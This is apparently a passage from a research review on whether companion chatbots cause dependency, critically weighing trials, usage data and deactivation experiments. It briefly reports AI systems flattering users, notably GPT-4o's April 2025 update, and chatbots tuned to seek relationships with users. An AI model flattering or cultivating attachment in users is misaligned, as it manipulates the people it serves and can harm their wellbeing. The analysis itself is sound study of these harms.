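After their last conversation, participants could say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. They were paid the same either way, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. About 44% chose to say goodbye, and the odds were twice as high after a month of use as after a single session. Farewells were most common when the chatbot was set to be moderately relationship-seeking, but they were also fairly common at the coldest setting. Overall, the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups did not clearly differ.

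People wanted future AI companionship more after a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot, while a single session had no detectable effect. This suggests that repetition matters, but people in the month-long trial answered right after a conversation, whereas those in the single-session group had not used the chatbot for weeks. A single session could have had an equally strong effect that faded before they were asked.

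None of this use brought a measurable benefit to mental health. Relationship-seeking made no difference to a combined measure of depression, anxiety and wellbeing, with a margin of error of only 0.05 standard deviations either way. Loneliness and social connection did not clearly change either. Conversations with the relationship-seeking chatbots lifted people's mood a little more at the time, but this advantage also shrank. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy.

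Kirk and colleagues interpret the whole pattern as a separation of wanting from liking, in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less. They acknowledge that excitement also fades in good marriages while attachment deepens, but argue that a deepening relationship should bring more understanding and some benefit, and that the relationship with the chatbot brought neither.

If they are right, the pattern is closer to *sensitisation* than to tolerance. Sensitisation means that an effect grows with repeated exposure, and in Berridge and Robinson's theory of addiction, wanting grows in this way. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* stresses that liking need not fall, and cites a ten-year study in which people who developed an alcohol problem wanted alcohol more over time but liked it as much as ever. Whether a user's enjoyment of a chatbot fades or holds steady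 therefore doesn't show by itself whether their use is becoming compulsive.

The same review describes an experiment that shows why statements about sadness or future plans are an imperfect measure of wanting. Cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. They insisted that both were worthless, yet pressed the cocaine button more often. This kind of wanting shows in behaviour, and the trial recorded little behaviour beyond the farewells.

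According to the review, people may also take larger doses without getting less pleasure from a drug, because they become used to its unpleasant effects. Similarly, chatbot users could become used to the awkwardness of confiding in a machine. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who discussed personal matters were more comfortable sharing private thoughts than those who discussed policy, by 4 points in the first week and 9 in the last. People who feel less awkward may talk for longer, which would look like tolerance if only hours were counted.

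### Why the strongest setting was less popular

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked when the chatbot's relationship-seeking was set near +0.5, and were lower at +1. Only five settings were tested, so the exact peak is uncertain. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 commercial and open models and placed the typical 2025 release at about +0.28, so a chatbot at the peak would be only somewhat more relationship-seeking than the ones people were already using.

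Like the backlash against OpenAI's April 2025 update, this inverted U fits peak shift better than Staddon's open-ended preference for extremes. But the fit is only rough because the scale includes no human messages for comparison. To show that +0.5 exaggerates a natural cue, researchers would have to score messages from real friends the same way, and some friends might well score above +1.

Kirk and colleagues compare the decline at +1 to the *uncanny valley*, the unease people feel at a robot that looks almost human. They suggest that strong displays of emotion and claims of lived experience go beyond what people expect of a machine. Their preliminary tests make it unlikely that the replies had simply become incoherent. A more ordinary possibility is that people dislike being lied to, as when a chatbot recalls childhood holidays that its user knows it never had.

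A study could separate these explanations by telling half the readers that a person wrote the replies, as Cheng and colleagues did in their study of quarrels. If the strongest replies are too gushing, as peak shift implies, they should put readers off whoever is said to have written them. If readers instead object to a machine behaving like a person or making false claims about its past, they should respond better to the same replies when told a person wrote them.

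Whatever caused the decline, the trial is weak evidence on whether users come to need stronger replies, because each participant stayed at one setting throughout. Those at +0.5 may have grown used to it and been ready for +1 by the fourth week, but they had no chance to try it.

### The 23% with a dependency profile

Kirk and colleagues also looked for signs of dependency in individuals. They fitted one line to each person's ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and another to that person's weekly ratings of separation distress. Then they sorted people into four groups by whether each line rose or fell. In 23.0% of cases, liking fell while distress rose, a pattern they describe as showing signals of dependency formation.

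Sorting people this way would put many of them in that group by chance, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. Any slope counts, however slight, and the line for distress is based on only four weekly answers. If both lines were just noise, each would fall half the time, and a quarter of participants would appear to be forming a dependency.

Overall, distress rose in 68.2% of people and liking fell in 41.1%. If the two were unrelated, both would happen in 28.0% of people (0.682 × 0.411).

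| Liking | Distress | Observed | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% | 40.2% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% | 28.0% |
| Rose | Fell | 13.8% | 18.8% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% | 13.1% |

The supposed dependency pattern was therefore less common than it would have been if liking and distress were unrelated. In most people, the two rose or fell together. The 23% figure doesn't establish a rate of dependency, or even show that anything unusual was happening in those people.

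The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more reliable, because noise should affect all of them about equally. Roughly 25% of people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot showed the profile, compared with 21% of those who used a relationship-avoiding one. The evidence for this difference is borderline (one-sided p = 0.025). Between people who discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking chatbot and people who debated policy with a relationship-avoiding one, the difference was about 9 percentage points, and the evidence was stronger (p = 0.002).

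Even a reliable difference may add little to what the averages already show. Liking tended to fall with the relationship-seeking chatbots and rise with the others, while distress rose for about two-thirds of people overall. If the share of people whose liking fell was only 6 percentage points higher in the relationship-seeking groups, that alone would produce a difference of about 4 points in the share of people with the profile (0.68 × 6 ≈ 4), even if the chatbots had not made anyone want them more.

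The trial also differed greatly from the conditions in which people report compulsive use. Participants had twenty conversations of five to ten minutes, less than three and a half hours in a month, while the teenager on Reddit reported 89 hours in a week. They earned £12 an hour, plus bonuses for completing each week, and dropped out at similar rates whichever chatbot they had, so their attendance does not show that they wanted to come back. Nobody was trying to cut down, either. Longer or freer use might produce stronger effects, or people might get bored and leave if they weren't paid to stay.

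### Letting users choose the setting

The most direct test of tolerance would let people adjust the chatbot's warmth themselves. Researchers could build an app with an unnumbered warmth dial, set each user's dial to a random starting position, and let users move it whenever they liked for three months. They would pay users for filling in surveys but not for using the app.

If users develop tolerance, they should gradually turn the dial up while their enjoyment stays level or falls. If they only habituate, their enjoyment should fall while they leave the dial alone or turn it down, and many would gradually stop using the chatbot. If they spend more hours on it while both their enjoyment and the dial hold steady, another cause is more likely, such as a good story, a lonely period or more free time.

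People might also turn the dial up because they are curious or have learned what they like. To separate these motives from tolerance, the researchers could secretly lower the warmth by one step for some users in the first week and for others in the tenth. If users develop tolerance, those in the tenth week should miss the lost warmth more and turn the dial back up sooner. The researchers could then look separately at people who set themselves a daily limit and kept breaking it, since tolerance matters most if it makes such limits harder to keep.

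Companies may already have some of this evidence. OpenAI and other developers let users choose a friendlier or more businesslike chatbot, so they could check their records to see whether people who choose the friendlier one later write their own instructions asking it to be even friendlier.

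## How chatbot use is distributed, and whether heavy use causes harm

People who talk to a chatbot for hours every day are rare, so they barely affect the average in a survey or an experiment. Personal conversation with chatbots is much more common. About 15% of ChatGPT conversations are requests for life advice, and nearly half of those concern relationships or other problems between people, according to an internal OpenAI document reported by the New York Times and described in Faisal (2026), *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*. To find out whether chatbots harm their heaviest users, researchers have to study those users separately and work out whether their troubles began before or after the heavy use.

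### Emotional conversations among the heaviest users

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) searched more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotion without any person reading them. A language model answered 25 questions about each conversation, such as whether the user expressed affection or the chatbot used a pet name. The researchers called each question a classifier.

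The study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because the researchers expected speech to stir more emotion than text. Each day they identified the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages and added any new ones to a group of "power users". They compared this group with randomly chosen voice users.

The power users triggered every classifier more often, and some of them, including the one for pet names, more than twice as often. But emotional conversations were unusual even in this group. Among about 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English, most triggered most classifiers in less than 1% of their conversations. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. The researchers ranked users separately for each classifier, so the top tenth for affection may not be the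 same people as the top tenth for seeking support.

Most of the heaviest voice users were therefore talking about something other than their feelings, so a need for emotional comfort can't explain why they talked so much. The chatbot's approval could still be part of the reason, because the classifiers looked mostly for intimacy and distress. For example, most of them wouldn't flag a chatbot for telling a student that her question is excellent, even though that validates her.

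A survey of 4,076 voice users found smaller differences. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality, but only a minority of either group considered it a friend. The survey probably missed many of the people it was meant to reach, because it appeared only on ChatGPT's website and voice mode had started out on phones.

Phang and colleagues also followed the power users for up to three months. Among those active on at least 14 days, the share of conversations with emotional signs mostly stayed level or fell, though it rose for a small number of users. If emotional use normally escalated, that share should have risen for many more of them. The researchers could not tell whether the users whose share rose were responding to the chatbot or to something in their lives, such as a divorce.

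### What 0.15% of users means

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates attachment at 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages, according to DIGIT. The estimate covers all of ChatGPT rather than its heaviest voice users.

Platformer calculated that OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% amounted to 1.2 million people, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) reported that ChatGPT had close to a billion weekly users by July 2026, so the same rate would give about 1.5 million people. But the rate may have changed, because OpenAI has replaced its models several times since it made the estimate and people who joined recently may be more casual users.

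Based on the two percentages, about one in five of these users' messages shows attachment (0.03/0.15) if they each send as many messages as other users, and about one in fifty does if they send ten times as many.

If 0.15% of users show signs of attachment in a given week, the share who do so over a year could be anywhere from 0.15% to 7.8%. It would be 0.15% if the same small group had a lasting problem and showed signs every week, and 7.8% (52 × 0.15%) if a much larger number of people each had one bad week. OpenAI could narrow the range by publishing how many of the users it flags in one week are flagged again a month later.

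False alarms could inflate the estimate, as they can with questionnaires for rare problems. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand, two-thirds of the 0.15% would be mistakes. The method could also miss people who are strongly attached but never mention it to the chatbot.

### The four-week trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab also ran a randomised trial, which Phang and colleagues describe alongside the conversation study. The researchers gave 2,539 people ChatGPT accounts and asked them to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a voice with an engaging personality or a voice with a neutral, professional one. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss set personal topics, such as a treasured memory, set impersonal topics, such as budgeting, or whatever they liked. Of those recruited, 981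 (39%) finished the trial, or about 109 for each of the nine combinations.

On average, participants ended the month less lonely, but they also socialised less. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so we can't tell from it what would have happened without one, which was Tappin's question. Loneliness might have fallen anyway, for instance because the weather improved.

The finding that drew most attention was that people who spent longer with the chatbot were lonelier at the end and socialised less. The heaviest users also showed clear increases in emotional dependence and problematic use. But participants chose how long to continue after the required five minutes, so someone having a bad month may have talked for longer because of it.

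Participants in the trial averaged 5.3 minutes of chatbot use a day. Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes, far below the heaviest use people describe on Reddit. The trial first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so its baseline included any attachment that formed in the first few days.

Comparisons between the assigned versions should be more reliable, but the main analysis loses some of that reliability by comparing people who spent equal amounts of time on different versions, because the version itself could affect how long they stayed. If the engaging voice kept almost everyone talking for ten minutes, while text kept only the loneliest people that long, comparing the ten-minute users would set ordinary voice users against unusually lonely text users. Voice would then look beneficial even if it had no effect. In this analysis, users of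 both voices had less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than text users. With longer use, the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than text.

The comparison between the engaging voice and the neutral one is the most relevant to the supernormal-stimulus view. The engaging voice expressed more emotion, but participants did not clearly express more in return. Among the tenth of participants who spent the most time with the chatbot, the most common combination was the engaging voice with a free choice of topic, which fits the idea that warmth keeps people talking. However, that tenth is only 98 people, or about 11 per combination if the combination had no effect on time spent, so a few extra people could have put any combination first.

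The trial and the platform data disagree about whether voice or text users show more emotional signs. In a preliminary check of almost 400,000 ordinary conversations, voice conversations triggered most classifiers three to ten times as often as text ones. But in the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, OpenAI reports that text users showed more emotional signs, averaged across messages. The two analyses count differently, but the most likely reason for the reversal is that people who want to talk about their feelings tend to choose voice. People also choose how much time they spend with a chatbot, so differences between heavy and light users may likewise reflect who chooses heavy use.

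### Three explanations for the same correlation

A lonely man who talks to a chatbot for two hours every night would give the same survey answers in three different situations. The chatbot may have replaced evenings he used to spend with friends. His friends may have moved away first, and he took up the chatbot to make up for it, as the theory of compensatory use would suggest. Or he may have started working nights, which cut him off from his friends and left him awake at four in the morning with nobody else to talk to.

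Halving the man's chatbot use would have a different effect in each case. If the chatbot had replaced his friends, he should become less lonely once he had time to see them again. If his friends had moved away, he should stay as lonely or become lonelier. If night shifts had caused both his loneliness and his chatbot use, his loneliness should hardly change. Randomly assigning people different amounts of use would therefore show whether use causes loneliness. Randomly giving some people regular company would show whether loneliness causes use. The man whose friends had moved away should then use the chatbot less, while the night worker might still use it because he was bored at four in the morning.

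Loneliness and chatbot use could also feed each other, in which case both experiments would show an effect.

Most researchers have instead followed people over time and measured which changed first. This rules out some explanations, but a night job that began between two surveys could still explain a rise in both chatbot use and loneliness. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start doesn't fully solve the problem either, because questionnaires are imprecise. Suppose that people's loneliness stays constant for a year, that chatbots have no effect on it, and that lonelier people use chatbots more (a correlation of 0.3). If 80% of the variation in questionnaire scores is real and the rest is noise, adjusting for the first score removes only part of the difference in loneliness between heavy and light users. Chatbot use one standard deviation above average would then appear to make people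 about 0.06 standard deviations lonelier a year later. That is close to the size of the effects in the longest study of Character.AI users.

### A year with Character.AI

*Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, reports an earlier, one-time survey of Character.AI users by the same researchers. The sample was 1,131 people, 244 of whom also shared their chats (Stanford University, 2026). Those who used the app for companionship tended to report lower wellbeing, especially if they used it intensively, confided in it a lot and had little support from other people. The university's article says that opening up to chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse". A single survey cannot show that, because people who already feel worse may have more to confide.

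*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users and contacted them again about a year later, when only 439 responded. Most of the others had left the survey platform, but people who used the app intensively were also less likely to return, so the follow-up underrepresents the users of most concern.

About a quarter of those who returned (108 people) had stopped using the app. People who had used it more intensively at the start were more likely to continue, with the odds nearly doubling for each standard deviation increase in intensity. Those who had come mainly for companionship were no more likely to continue than those who had come for other reasons, though the study could have missed a modest difference. If approval kept people using the app, companionship users would probably stay longer, since they presumably get more of it. Among the 331 who continued,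 the number who described their chatbot as some kind of companion rose from 173 to 217, so some people who came for other reasons seem to have grown closer to it.

Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing a year later, once the analysis controlled for initial wellbeing and for use at the second survey. People who were using the app heavily at the second survey did have lower wellbeing then, but a correlation at one point in time can't show that heavy use was the cause. For example, someone who lost a partner in the eighth month could have been both unhappy and talking to a chatbot every night by the twelfth.

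Zhang and colleagues then asked whether heavy users were less happy because they saw less of other people. The table gives standardised coefficients for three kinds of chatbot use at the second survey.

| Kind of use | Link with time spent with people in person | Link with wellbeing through in-person time | Remaining link with wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Companionship | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
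| Self-disclosure | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

The study concludes that lower in-person contact mainly explains the link with wellbeing, because the remaining links in the last column are not statistically significant. But those links are at least twice as large as the ones that run through in-person time, which account for between a quarter and a third of the association on the study's own estimates. The sample was too small to show whether the rest of the association is real, so the lack of significance doesn't show that it is zero.

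The study also measured in-person time only at the second survey, so it cannot show whether heavy users' time with other people had declined. Heavy users saw less of other people at that point than lighter users did, but some may have been just as solitary before they downloaded the app.

A trial could settle this, but it would have to be large. If cutting a person's use by one standard deviation raised their wellbeing by 0.08 standard deviations, researchers would need about 2,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Experiments that take chatbots away altogether change people's use by more, so they can use smaller groups. A company with a billion users could easily recruit enough heavy users willing to accept a daily limit if randomly assigned one.

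### Changes in both directions

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a 2026 study by Folk and Dunn, is better suited to finding out whether companionship use or loneliness comes first. They followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months and tested whether each predicted the other. The results depended on how they measured loneliness.

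People who increased their social use of chatbots became lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later increased their use, but greater use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

Both results could be true, because someone can feel more isolated this month without having lost any friends. The answer to a single question also varies more with a person's mood that day, which could make it more sensitive to small changes or more likely to produce a result that doesn't replicate. Folk and Dunn urge caution because the analyses were exploratory. Their study is reasonable evidence that disconnected people turn to chatbots, and weaker evidence that chatbots make them lonelier.

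*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a quasi-experiment, a design between a survey and a trial, that compared how Reddit users' writing changed after they took up companion chatbots with how it changed among similar people who had not. The chatbot users came to write more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts, but they also expressed more emotion and wrote more about other people. This method removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as shyness. It would still mislead if people tended to download a companion app soon after a break-up, because the break-up could change their writing too.

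### Why similar use affects people differently

The MIT Media Lab's survey of 404 regular users of companion chatbots suggests that time spent is a poor guide to harm. *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) accounts for about half of the differences in loneliness between these users. Neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low), social network size and problematic use were all linked to loneliness. How often people used a chatbot had no significant correlation with loneliness, and session length did not directly predict it.

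Longer sessions were related to loneliness through problematic use, so an hour with a chatbot may be a bad sign only if the person cannot stop. This fits the idea that loss of control matters more than heavy use. But the researchers adapted their measure of problematic use from an internet scale that also covers preferring to socialise online and going online to feel better. Lonely people are likely to score highly on both even if they have no trouble stopping, so these questions may account for part of the link.

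Liu and colleagues also sorted the 404 users into seven profiles. People with similar patterns of use could fall into very different profiles, some reporting more social confidence and others at risk of further isolation. The profiles are useful descriptions, but they don't show that users naturally fall into seven groups. The sorting method divides any set of people into as many groups as the researchers request, and they chose seven partly because the groups were easy to interpret.

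The survey also gives a reason to doubt that most people come to these apps because they need approval. Only about 12% of participants first tried a companion chatbot for companionship, while 31% did so out of curiosity about the technology. People's reasons can change with use, as they seem to have on Character.AI, but in this survey companionship was no more common as a reason for continuing (10%).

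The role a chatbot plays may matter as well as the person using it. *Frictionless Love* drew 8,207 accounts of interactions with AI companions from 248,830 posts in seven Reddit communities. It grouped the companions into ten roles, such as soulmate, philosopher and coach, and looked for Griffiths's six components of addiction in the accounts. Companions in the role of romantic partner were often associated with mood modification (38%) and strong attachment (15%). Disruption to people's lives was more common with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%).

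If loving approval were the main danger, one would expect chatbots acting as romantic partners to disrupt people's lives more than those acting as coaches. But the posts are weak evidence for ranking the roles, because the researchers inferred signs of addiction from the text without interviewing anyone, and they took only popular posts from the Character.AI forum, which may favour dramatic stories. They also replaced Griffiths's tolerance component with "attachment to chatbot", so the 15% for romantic partners is not evidence of tolerance. The result for coaches may simply reflect the people who want one, who are often struggling to reach a goal and would have more disruption to write about whichever chatbot they used.

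## What happens when people stop, compared with leaving social media

Surveys of heavy users cannot establish cause and effect, so some researchers have had people stop using chatbots and recorded whether they felt better, worse or about the same. This also lets the researchers look for withdrawal.

### How withdrawal differs from missing something

Caffeine is the simplest example of withdrawal. A person who drinks four cups of coffee a day and suddenly stops will often have a headache by the next day. The headache usually peaks within two days and is gone in a little over a week, though a cup of coffee ends it within the hour. Nicotine withdrawal peaks in the first week and fades over the next few weeks.

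Withdrawal symptoms fade with time, which helps researchers distinguish them from other reasons for feeling worse. A lonely person who gives up a chatbot may feel worse because it was easing their loneliness, but that distress should last until something else eases it. Someone who relied on a chatbot for spreadsheets will be annoyed when they have spreadsheets to do and fine on the weekend. People in any of these situations might feel worse on the first day, so researchers have to question them repeatedly for weeks.

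Going back to the chatbot suggests withdrawal only if people return to end their distress and the distress then lifts, since people also go back to things because they are useful. Kirk and colleagues' measure of separation distress does not meet this standard because it did not cover the days after people stopped.

### Two weeks without ChatGPT

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a *deactivation experiment*, a study that pays randomly chosen users to give up a product for a time and compares them with people who keep it. The researchers recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services for 14 days in one group (306 people) and for one day in the other (319). The one-day block was meant to make the comparison group also feel they were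 taking part in a study of abstinence. The extension could detect messages sent to ChatGPT from any device, but the researchers had to rely on participants' own reports of using rival chatbots on their phones.

The table shows how much more the 14-day group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | Unlikely (p = 0.03) |
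| Loneliness two weeks after the block ended | −0.16 | Unlikely (p = 0.02) |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 | Unlikely (p = 0.02) |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 | Unlikely (p = 0.02) |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | Borderline (p = 0.05) |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | Easily |
| Emotional state two weeks after the block ended | +0.08 | Easily |

Emotional state did not change significantly during the two weeks either. The fall in loneliness is small and uncertain, with a margin of error from about 0.01 to 0.19. But the daily reports are consistent with a fall, because the gap between the groups in how many people they dealt with widened over that time.

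Participants' own explanations were mostly ordinary. In 7.7% of the written answers, people described asking friends, relatives or colleagues for things they would otherwise have asked an AI for, such as a recipe. Another 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions. About 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives, and 9% reported negative or mixed changes. A chatbot could have these effects without flattering anyone, and a search engine that answered questions equally well might also reduce people's contact with each other.

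The effect on loneliness was larger after people had their chatbots back, which is odd. The two estimates are imprecise, so the true effect may not have grown at all. Participants may also have kept up their new contacts. They reported using AI considerably less than the one-day group did, but among the 326 who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' use did not clearly differ. People's impressions of their use had apparently changed more than the use itself. This discrepancy is a reason for some caution about loneliness, which is also self-reported, because someone who has gone without AI for two weeks may want to believe that it did them good.

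Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but how much time they usually spent on it each day made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years. Early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways.

### No average withdrawal, and few compulsive users

On average, the experiment shows no sign of withdrawal. People's mood did not clearly worsen, and their use did not surge when the block ended, as it might have if cravings had built up over the two weeks. Of the 263 treated participants who finished, 81% complied fully. Counting the 43 who dropped out as non-compliant, at least 70% of the group stayed off AI for the full two weeks. Most smokers who quit without help relapse within about a week, but unlike those smokers, the participants were paid $80 to abstain.

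The payment probably affected the results. In the one-day group, who earned $5.71 for abstaining, about 8% of those who finished slipped. If the treated group had slipped at that rate every day, only 29% would have lasted two weeks (0.916¹⁴ ≈ 0.29). More did, either because the larger payment kept people from slipping or because most slips come from a few people who slip easily. The payment may also explain why more of the treated group finished the study (86%, against 74%). If abstaining had been miserable, one would expect fewer of them to finish.

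The study could still have missed a brief rise in distress. Zhao and colleagues averaged mood over four surveys, the first about three days into the block. If people had been 0.4 standard deviations more distressed at that survey and back to normal at the other three, the average would have risen by only 0.1, which could be due to chance in a study of this size. Participants also rated their mood in short daily surveys, and a day-by-day plot of those ratings would be more likely to show a brief rise. The researchers also recorded the date of each person's first slip. If these slips clustered in the first few days, that would suggest withdrawal, whereas an even spread over the two weeks would suggest that deadlines caused them.

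The larger problem is who took part. Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations they shared. The researchers also excluded anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week, which was necessary in practice but removed the people most likely to suffer. Suppose that 1% of ordinary users are compulsive and that the screening missed all of them. The treated group would then include about three compulsive users, and if each became one standard deviation more miserable, the group's average would move by only 0.01 standard deviations. The result is good news for people who use ChatGPT at work, but it provides little evidence about people who repeatedly delete and reinstall a companion app.

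### Giving up Facebook and Instagram

Zhao and colleagues borrowed their design from research on social media. Hunt Allcott of Stanford University and colleagues (2020) paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks, which improved an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes a far larger version, run with Meta before the 2020 American election. The researchers enrolled 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and paid 27% of them $150 to stay away for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay away for one week.

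Leaving Facebook improved a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of a typical psychological treatment. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 standard deviations, but this was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Exploratory analysis suggested that the benefit was mainly among over-35s for Facebook and women under 25 for Instagram.

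The evidence does not show that leaving ChatGPT affects mood differently from leaving social media. Two weeks after the ChatGPT block, the treated group's mood was 0.08 standard deviations better. This difference was larger than the one for Facebook, but the study was more than thirty times smaller, and the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Zhao and colleagues had designed the study to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations.

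The Meta experiments also don't show that people can leave social media without withdrawal. The final survey took place at least six weeks after people had left and covered how they had felt over the past four weeks, so it would have missed distress in the first two. The comparison group was also off the platform for the first week, so any early distress would have affected both groups.

The experiments are more informative about what people did with the time. Phone records showed that most of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, went to other apps. By contrast, people who stopped using ChatGPT reported seeing more people. This could be a real difference between the products, but Zhao and colleagues relied on self-reports, as the 2020 Facebook study did. Allcott and colleagues point out that such reports had not shown the switch to other apps. The contrast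 is only suggestive until someone tracks how people spend the time freed from ChatGPT.

They also used their data to test how reliable the kind of survey evidence that dominates research on chatbots is. When they estimated the effect of social media from the usual correlations instead of the experiment, the estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions. A survey linking heavy chatbot use to loneliness could therefore overstate the harm, understate it or get its direction wrong.

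### Measuring habit and weak self-control

A deactivation experiment shows how a product affects people, but not how much of their use they would rather do without. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes an experiment that tried to measure this unwanted use. The paper defines addiction by two components, *habit formation*, which means that use today increases use later, and a *self-control problem*, which means that people plan to use something less and then fail to.

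In 2020, researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements and installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To measure habit, they paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, it was still 12 minutes a day lower, roughly a fifth of the original reduction.

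To measure self-control, the researchers let some participants set daily limits on their own apps. A person with no self-control problem doesn't need a limit, because they can stop without one. Yet 89% of those offered limits set them, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. On average, participants would have paid $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks.

The two components reinforce each other. If temptation adds 30 minutes to each day's use, and each extra minute today adds 0.4 of a minute tomorrow, the excess is 30 minutes on the first day, 42 on the second and 47 on the third, and it settles at 30/(1 − 0.4) = 50 minutes. Using a fuller model of this kind, the researchers estimated that self-control problems, amplified by habit, account for 31% of social media use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. The figure was under ten minutes for 22% of participants and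 more than 100 minutes for 13%.

The estimate has weaknesses. The participants had answered an advertisement for the study, the pandemic had just begun, and the researchers guided them through setting their limits, which few people would do unprompted. The 31% is also a share of use, not of users. Most of this excess is use that people regret in an ordinary way, such as an evening spent scrolling, and is well short of an addiction a psychiatrist would diagnose.

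None of the chatbot trials described so far has produced such a percentage. Zhao and colleagues did part of this work by checking use after a period of abstinence, and they found no clear lasting change in the ChatGPT records. But neither they nor the other teams offered people a way to limit their own use. Researchers could easily apply this method to chatbots, and it is relevant to the dispute with the sceptics because it doesn't treat long hours as proof of compulsion. A novelist who enjoys six hours a day with a chatbot would decline the limit, while a compulsive user who spends one hour might pay for it.

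### How the two products differ

Approval on social media comes from people. When a holiday photo gets fifty likes, the user and everyone else who sees the post can tell that fifty acquaintances noticed it. A chatbot's praise is private and doesn't raise the user's social standing. Vasiliu draws a similar contrast between social media's many-sided exchanges and a chatbot's individual, intimate ones.

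People therefore lose different things when they leave social media and when they leave a companion app. Those who quit Instagram may miss invitations and news of their friends. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song describe this as a collective trap, in which people who would prefer a platform not to exist stay because everyone else is there. It can thus be quite reasonable to stay on Instagram despite wanting to leave. Quitting a companion app doesn't cut users off from their friends, so repeated failure to quit is somewhat better evidence of lost control, unless the user considers the companion itself a friend.

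A social media feed keeps supplying new material as long as the user scrolls, whereas a chatbot conversation stops unless the user thinks of something to write. That effort should make chatbots easier to put down. But a chatbot conversation is about whatever is on the user's mind, while a feed is mostly about other people, and this could make chatbots harder to put down. Someone going through a divorce can run out of relevant Instagram posts in ten minutes but can keep discussing the divorce with a chatbot.

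The companies also make money differently. Social media platforms sell advertising, so they earn a little more from each extra minute of use. A chatbot subscriber pays the same for ten messages a month as for a thousand, and the thousand cost the company more to answer. A subscription business therefore has more reason to want customers who are too attached to cancel than customers who spend long hours chatting. But this difference is fading, because OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026.

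### Replika in 2023 and the end of GPT-4o

Companies have twice run something like a deactivation experiment on users without their consent. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play from its app, around the time Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop handling Italian users' data. Companions that had been sexually affectionate the day before began changing the subject. In March the company restored the feature for users who had joined before the change.

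The second case was the loss of GPT-4o, the model whose flattery had embarrassed OpenAI in April 2025. When GPT-5 replaced it that August, some users were distraught, and one complained on Reddit that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, then permanently withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. With 800 million users, that is 800,000 people, all of whom had to pay for the model and select it manually.

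Vasiliu discusses a study of posts on a Replika forum, which found grief, anger and a sense of loss. He likens these reactions to withdrawal and infers that erotic role-play, more than companionship itself, raises the risk of compulsive use. That inference goes too far, because a person can be heartbroken over losing something they never had trouble controlling. The posts show that people valued the feature, and many described it as an answer to loneliness or trauma. Some of the anger also came from customers who had paid for the feature and lost it.

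Both episodes are evidence that instant availability does not fully explain attachment. Replika and ChatGPT still answered as quickly as before, at any hour, but the manner of their replies had changed, and people were bereft. The supernormal-stimulus view would predict this reaction if GPT-5 simply supplied less approval, but it would be equally expected if people had grown fond of a particular character.

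### Withdrawal or grief

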